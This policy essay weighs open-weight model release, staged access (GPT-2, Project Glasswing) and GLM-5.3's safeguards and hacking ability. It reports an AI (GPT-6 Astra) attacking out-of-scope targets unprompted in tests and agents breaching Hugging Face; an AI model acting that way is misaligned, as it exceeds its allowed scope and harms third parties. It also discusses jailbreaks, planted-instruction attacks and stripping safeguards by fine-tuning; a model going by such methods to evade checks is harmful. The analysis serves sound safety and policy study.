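Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States is well placed to develop open models that lack dangerous abilities and have safeguards users can't easily remove. It leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and its releases could spread these safety methods. Hedlin warns that if the United States banned open models, Chinese ones would spread without competition. An article in Just Security also warned that ending American open-weight development would push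 users towards Chinese models and probably wouldn't slow China down.

Open models appear to differ in safety. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such instructions at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so openness wasn't the cause of DeepSeek's poor result.

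The evidence that users will switch to a safer model is much weaker. RedMonk (2026) reports that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The Manhattan Institute gives several measures of their use:

- From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and American ones for 36.5%.
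- Users had published 151,448 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models there, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models.
- On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. By April 2026 Chinese labs handled more than 45%.

OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. But gpt-oss had been available since August 2025, and its better resistance to attack did not stop Chinese models from gaining users. The Manhattan Institute blames irregular American releases, which are hard for developers to plan around. Chinese companies also offer low prices and looser licences. Of their releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% carried one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. If this explanation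 is right, a safer model will displace others only by also beating them on price, licence and regularity of releases.

Displacement would also reduce only some harms. A business that switches to a safer model gets an assistant that is harder for strangers to hijack. But an attacker will pick whichever model is most useful and least restricted. Even if nine in ten businesses abandoned GLM-5.3, the attacker could still download it. Losing users might eventually leave its developer with less money to improve it, but that is a slow and uncertain way to reduce attacks.

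Hedlin's second argument does not depend on displacement. If the US and China both published advanced open models, they could make comparable promises about safety, and China would have less reason to suspect that American proposals were meant to hold its companies back. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards, and to prefer such models in its own purchasing. He also suggests that closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' answers.

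### The open letter of July 2026

The argument became public after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which make most of their AI money from closed models, signed it, but Anthropic did not.

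The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company can. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since attackers can also break into the companies that develop them.

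Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open models would miss the real threats, because criminals are rarely legitimate American businesses and a hostile government could train a model in secret. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against companies that train models on answers from competitors' models at industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

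Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over who gains from open access. He thought it "at least as likely" that attackers would benefit more than defenders, and gave the example of biology, where he expected defences to take years. Neither side's general claim holds for every field. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, where Hugging Face's investigation supports them, although a single incident is weak evidence of how often defenders need an open model.

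The two sides also differ on what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which implies that a developer may publish after an inconclusive test. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes this explicit, and would permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question but did not say what should happen if they were inconclusive. This is a large omission if Krueger is right that current tests cannot show that a system is safe.

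Both sides have money at stake. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that more open models mean more buyers for Nvidia's chips. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many of those buyers are too small to design their own chips. Replit, a signatory that builds its services on other companies' models, gets those models more cheaply. OpenAI may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

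Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free Chinese models compete with them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Amodei denied that he was protecting the business. He opposed a ban that would have removed competitors, which is some evidence for his denial, but his proposals on chips and on copying models would hinder those competitors. General claims about safety from either side deserve less weight than tests that outsiders can repeat.

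On 28 July another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. Willison counted 1,324 employees of leading AI companies among the signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter shows that people at competing companies wanted coordination they could not easily arrange themselves, although it was not about open weights.

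The debate continued in late September, when Anthropic published its critical report on GLM-5.3. In October, MIT Technology Review described a dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from holding too much power. That benefit doesn't depend on whether defenders gain more than attackers, so better security tests would not resolve the whole disagreement.

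### What European law requires

The law sometimes takes part of the decision away from the publisher. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It waives this duty for developers that publish the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify for the exemption.

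The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations in training. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't forbid publication, but a developer will struggle to show that it has reduced a risk if anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

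The threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token, or fragment of text, for each parameter in use. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters, or weights, for any one token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold even if the whole model has a trillion parameters. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the weights may be public by then.

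### US policy and export controls

The United States has no comparable federal law. Commey notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models. A year later the administration was close to finishing a process, which Forlini described as technically voluntary, for developers to submit their most advanced models for review before release. Hedlin was still arguing against a ban on open models in late September 2026.

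Export controls give the US government more power, but mostly over unpublished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. They were unavailable for nearly three weeks.

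The government could do this because one company held the weights and controlled every user's access. Four days after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, and no American licence requirement could stop people from downloading it. US export rules exclude "published" information in general, as an article in Lawfare explains. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights also excluded published weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

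The US can act earlier by limiting exports of the chips that developers need for training. Commey points out that this may delay future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. The US relaxed part of this policy in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. China's rules require security assessments for some public AI services, but they give Chinese regulators no way to recall copies of models abroad.

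### Cooperation in return for scheduled releases

American AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate against security threats without being prosecuted as a cartel. They are particularly worried about Chinese companies stealing their models or training on the models' answers. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

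This would let the companies share evidence about risks with less legal danger. It would replace their separate judgements with an independent evaluator's, so the most optimistic company would no longer determine whether something is published. Regular releases would also be a fairer test of the displacement argument than gpt-oss was.

The proposal's effect on safety depends on the evaluation. A public schedule puts pressure on evaluators to approve each model on time, so the law would have to let them delay a release without penalty to the company. They would also need a fixed limit on risk. If they compared each model only with the best Chinese one, American releases would become riskier whenever Chinese releases did. The institute itself concedes that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers'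 trade secrets. For cyber capabilities, there may already be no such models, because one that matched GLM-5.3 would have many of the same dangers.

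## Choosing who gets access first, and for how long

A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model within months may not be able to prevent misuse, but it can decide who can use its own model until then. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found far more software flaws than anyone could repair before a similar open-weight model came out.

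### What a delay is for

A developer can use a delay before general release to learn how people misuse the model, to fix the model, or to let defenders repair the systems it can attack. Who should get access first depends on the purpose of the delay. Vetted security teams are good at repairing software but unlikely to misuse a model, so a developer learns little about misuse by watching them. It learns more by letting anyone use a weaker version. Fixing the model helps only if the fix lasts after release, and users' ability to undo fixes is a serious problem with open weights.

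For repairs, the delay does its job if defenders finish before attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere:

*time to find + time to confirm + time to repair + time to install < time until an equivalent is available*

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which flaw an update repaired. Anyone who hasn't installed the update may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

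Even a delay that is too short protects people from the flaws that go through all four steps before it ends. But once attackers have an equivalent model, delaying further mostly keeps the original model from defenders.

### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 could write fairly convincing passages of text. OpenAI withheld the full version at first because it was worried about malicious uses, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) recalls. It then released four sizes over nine months:

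| Parameters | Date | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A research paper |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Samples of the models' text and a basic detector |
| 774 million | August 2019 | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A better detector |

Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller models, talked to other developers and shared the larger models with four research organisations. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. This was an argument about marginal risk, because it compared the full model with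 the version OpenAI had already released.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, only some discussion of spam and phishing, and admitted that it could not know about every threat.

The defensive work was left unfinished. OpenAI's new detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector needs such high accuracy because most text is human-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag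 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human-written ones.

Critics doubted that the delay could keep the model from anyone. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. They then replicated the full model at Brown University and published the weights before OpenAI did. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since the previous stage, but it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

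The last few months of the delay therefore can't have done much to stop a determined attacker. The earlier stages were more useful. They gave researchers time to study the models, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar policies for their own models. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2's text may not have been reliable enough to be worth misusing.

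### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders had no clear way to prepare for GPT-2, but they could use Mythos Preview to find and repair the same flaws before attackers did.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

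On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first users, since a single repair by a company with that many customers protects everyone who installs it.

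### What defenders found and repaired

Anthropic reported in an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Companies with their own engineers could act quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, with these results for high and critical flaws:

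| Step | Flaws by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic said that a repair took two weeks on average, and that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also pointed out that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

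The gap between findings and fixes then widened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public records in early September, with only 202 marked as fixed. By 2 November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells data on software flaws.

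VulnCheck's counts are accurate but make the repair rate look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's summary, which listed 629 flaws that maintainers had repaired, whether or not they had answered the report. Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of its findings, so they had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's figures imply a rate of 0.6%, but that is a share of all findings, including those maintainers hadn't been told about.

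Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Cornelißen recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws. After hours of checking, only one remained, and it was low-severity. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding before reporting it, and he says maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. Easy cases may explain part of that success, but better checking probably helps too.

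These figures exclude repairs that partners made to their own products. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners. That is much larger than the open-source total, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners repaired.

### Was the head start long enough?

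The length of the head start depends on when attackers could first download a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, suggested that in June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had already matched it at finding flaws. But the independent test behind this claim covered only one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than with Mythos Preview. Government testers later found GLM-5.2 far behind at turning flaws into working attacks.

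GLM-5.3 was much closer to Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, after its own two-week delay. That was 143 days after the Glasswing announcement, although some partners had started a few weeks before the announcement.

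People who report flaws usually wait about 45 days after a repair comes out before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If the repair takes two weeks, a flaw needs 59 days from the first report to the end of that period. Defenders therefore had to report it by 30 June to finish before GLM-5.3 came out. Other assumptions give very different deadlines:

| Time to repair | Time to install | Latest date for the report |
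|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 45 days | 30 June |
| 90 days | 45 days | 15 April |
| 14 days | 180 days | 15 February, before the project began |

The second row is for a maintainer who takes the full customary 90 days. The third row could apply to industrial or hospital equipment that its owners rarely update.

Checking the findings alone would have used up most of the head start. If reviewers checked the first 1,752 open-source flaws between 7 April and 22 May, they checked about 39 a day. At that rate, the remaining 4,450 would have taken until mid-September. Organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3's release. Even with a fast repair, that left them four weeks to find, confirm and report a flaw.

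The head start was probably long enough for well-staffed companies that could repair their own products and update users' software automatically. It was too short to repair most of the open-source flaws, but open-source projects were still better off than if attackers had got the model on the same day as maintainers. Attackers also don't necessarily know about every unrepaired flaw. By November, VulnCheck had found attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, though it could not count attacks that nobody noticed.

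On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published one in less than three. The security expert Alex Stamos came closer, estimating in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months from April before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws.

The length of the head start depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models on a combined measure, so attackers may have had to wait longer for some of Mythos Preview's abilities. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 performed as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If attackers could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards, Glasswing's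 head start over them was shorter than 143 days.

### Restricting one ability instead of the whole model

Glasswing kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities unrelated to hacking. A developer can instead release a model widely and restrict only its dangerous functions. Anthropic did this on 9 June with Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos model with added cyber safeguards.

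OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety policy. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The ordinary version, which OpenAI began rolling out two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

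This gives most users most of the model's benefits straight away. It also makes safety depend on filters that must distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's, and they can let attackers through or block defenders.

Vetting users doesn't make the model safe. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to. The attacks were simulated, but an honest security team with similar access could do real damage by accident.

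### Defenders who are left out

A vetted programme tends to favour large organisations, because they run the most widely used systems and can more easily meet the security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while about 200 organisations were in Glasswing or about to join. Price is another barrier, since Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out.

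Z.ai used this to argue for its own model, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders could not get Anthropic's best model while attackers could run a nearly as capable open one in secret. Saxe is right about the secrecy but exaggerates the difference in ability between the models available to each side. GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which defenders could already use, at least when its safeguards allowed.

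Safeguards can also block legitimate defenders, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July 2026 breach, as Axios reported. The intruders were OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation. An investigator may need to ask what a piece of attack code does or where an intruder could go next, and a filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker by the question alone.

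Vetting can solve this problem, but only if it happens before the emergency. A company that has just found an intruder can't wait for someone to process an application. Developers could register likely targets in advance and keep staff on call to lift the safeguards for a confirmed victim. An open model has the further advantage that investigators can run it on their own computers without sending sensitive records to another company.

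Vetted users also depend on whoever controls their access. After the US export order of 12 June shut off Mythos 5, about 100 vetted American organisations had to wait until 26 June to get it back, according to Sivesind.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing and a separate verification scheme with a single programme with three levels of access. CNA reports that the first level, for work such as investigating break-ins, is open to individual maintainers and to researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised attacks on systems to test their defences. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group, vetted by Anthropic and the US government, that tests systems such as power grids. This is fairer than a single list of partners, because people who need only modest access can get it without meeting the strictest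 requirements.

### What an announcement should specify

Nobody can tell whether a delay has achieved its purpose unless the developer has stated tests for it. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 within a few months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind, but it did not specify how serious the misuse or findings would have to be.

Anthropic was also vague about when it would release models like Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026 it wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had the strong safeguards a general release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic may have had good evidence by then that its new safeguards worked, but in its 2 June announcement it had not named any test they had to pass.

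A better announcement would specify the tests, the pass criteria, the decider and the end date. For a model that finds software flaws, it might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tests | Count how many reported serious flaws have a repair that users have had time to install. Have outside experts try to get around the safeguards. |
| Pass criteria | Repairs for 80% of those flaws have been out for at least 45 days. The experts get no complete attack from the model in 200 hours. |
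| Decider | A named committee with members from outside the company, which publishes its reasons. |
| End date | A decision within 140 days, or sooner if a comparable open-weight model appears. |

The developer should set the criteria before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to choose ones the model already meets. It should also count how many flaws are repaired, since the number found mostly measures how good the model is. The outside committee members should not all come from the first partners, who may benefit from having a tool their competitors lack.

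On the end date, the committee should decide whether to release the model rather than release it automatically. If the model fails the tests, the committee could extend the delay for a fixed period and explain what it expects to change by then. If a comparable open model appears before the end date, the developer should quickly widen access for defenders, because attackers no longer need the restricted model. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a wider range of defenders 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

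## Safeguards that survive publication: the release of GLM-5.3

Vetting users works only while the developer holds the weights. After a public release, any remaining protection must come from the model file itself or from other people, such as those who run hosting sites. GLM-5.3 is a good case for studying how much protection remains, because Z.ai took some precautions and several organisations have since tested the model.

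### What a download leaves behind

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to make it reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the model's weights. The screening and monitoring systems are separate, so people can run their own copy of the model without them.

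| Safeguard | While the developer runs the model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can spot abuse and cut off the user | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block some harmful exchanges | Optional for whoever runs the copy |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Work until someone removes them |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't supply it | Stays missing until someone trains the model on it or gives it the information |
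| Licence terms | The developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them | Bind only people who obey them or whom the developer can sue |

Trained refusals are fragile because the model still has the abilities it was trained not to use, as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss showed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how hard it is to trick.

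Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models against simulated attempts to retrain them ("Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs", 2024). Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then showed that modest changes to an attack could defeat this kind of protection ("On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs", 2024). They warned that developers can easily overestimate how durable a safeguard is.

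Refusals are still worth having, since they stop people who use the official version and aren't determined enough to look for an altered one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The best-known test of this is "Deep Ignorance" (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, using a filter with two stages:

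1. A simple program searches every document for terms from a list and flags the documents that might be a problem.
2. A small language model reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to leave out.

Most documents never reach the second stage, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models knew far less about the hazardous parts of biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker would. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering performed more than ten times better than methods that try to suppress knowledge after training.

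Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. An amateur would struggle to collect that much specialised text, but a well-funded group might manage it. The amount is tiny compared with the roughly 550 billion tokens the researchers used to train each model. Retraining a filtered model is therefore harder than removing refusals, but takes far less training than building a new model.

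The study's most important limit is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information to answer when the researchers supplied the relevant text, as a web search would. Filtering therefore helps most against people who rely on the model for information they can't find themselves. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one may be better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

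Later results are mixed. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering material on weapons of mass destruction out of training data lowered a model's score on harmful questions by 33%, measured relative to guessing, without making it worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI also filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but after malicious fine-tuning and with web access, the model still did about as well as o3 on biology tests. That fits the earlier finding about supplied information, but it doesn't show how much the filter achieved, because OpenAI published no unfiltered version for comparison.

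The evidence that filtering can be undone is stronger for Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. "Open-weight genome language model safeguards" (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability. Evo 2 works with genetic sequences, so the finding doesn't contradict the result for language models, but it is a reason to test each filter.

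Filtering would probably have been much less useful for GLM-5.3. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same knowledge of programming as writing or repairing one, so a developer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the model as a coding assistant. Z.ai's model card also states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. A filter on the base model's data would have had to prevent an ability that appeared only during that later training.

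### The two weeks before release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in about two weeks. The model card describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company had expected. Emergence is only part of the explanation, since Z.ai had also trained the model on cyber tasks.

Accounts differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Axios described a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners. But My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that customers could use it from the first day through Z.ai's coding products and API. If both are right, the partners probably had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers, and Z.ai delayed only the weights.

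Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios. My Big Plunge reported that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used Z.ai's systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, counted after experts had screened the results and removed duplicates. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws medium to high in severity. It had made 53 public by the time of the announcement and was keeping the rest private while it notified the projects.

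The release date is also slightly uncertain. Most accounts follow Z.ai's schedule and give 28 August, but the Italian website Noze, which examined the files on 2 September, dates them to 25 August. If Noze is right, the delay lasted 11 days instead of 14.

Other people started adapting the model almost immediately. Noze found that by 2 September users had downloaded one set of compressed copies 74,544 times, and others had converted the model for different kinds of hardware. These conversions make a model easier to run and have many legitimate uses, but they also meant that within days Z.ai's own page was only one of several places to get GLM-5.3.

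### What the licence requires

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under its own licence. Noze reads the licence as an almost word-for-word copy of the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive. Anyone may use, change, retrain, share and sell the model. Z.ai added one condition, that some companies must pass a security review before they use the model commercially.

The review applies only to a company that sells other people access to the model, or the ability to retrain it, in a way that gives them meaningful control over the inputs. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The licence exempts finished products that use the model for particular features, and services that only pass requests to a host run by someone else.

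Some invented examples show how narrow this is:

| User of GLM-5.3 | Does it need the review? |
|---|---|
| A cloud company with revenue of $200 billion that sells access to the model | Yes |
| A small subsidiary of that company selling the same access | Yes, because affiliates' revenue counts |
| A bank with revenue of $50 billion that builds the model into its customer app | No, because this is a finished product |
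| A hosting start-up with revenue of $5 million | No |
| A criminal group with its own computers | No |

Starting with the biggest hosts makes some sense, because they serve many customers, can monitor requests, and have too much to lose to ignore a licence. But an attacker who dislikes their rules can go to the start-up, which the licence doesn't require to monitor anyone. The licence has no other safety measure, not even a ban on harmful uses.

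The condition also does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters that Z.ai published under the ordinary MIT licence. Flash had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full model. Flash is weaker than the full model but still dangerous. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, it turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40. The attack took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes by a person.

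### How capable the published model is

Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and their results agree fairly well. Z.ai reported 54.4% of the available marks. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, reported about 61%, counting the best of three tries at each flaw. Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed one try at each flaw and reported 52%, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). All three scores are more than double GLM-5.2's.

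In Anthropic's report of 29 September, which counted only complete attacks as successes, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed every task.

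But by then Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems. Z.ai's own table also shows it behind Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.5%. The security company Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of them at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

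The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 of 16 marks, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. It then checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, including whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and tested again. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 marks and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 also reached the top level of attack on eight flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

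A developer that accepted the 0.61 score without checking it could have published the model in good faith as less dangerous than its predecessor. The Japanese team was suspicious because other testers had already reported high scores, but a developer may have no such reports before a release. Developers should therefore check low scores at least as carefully as high ones.

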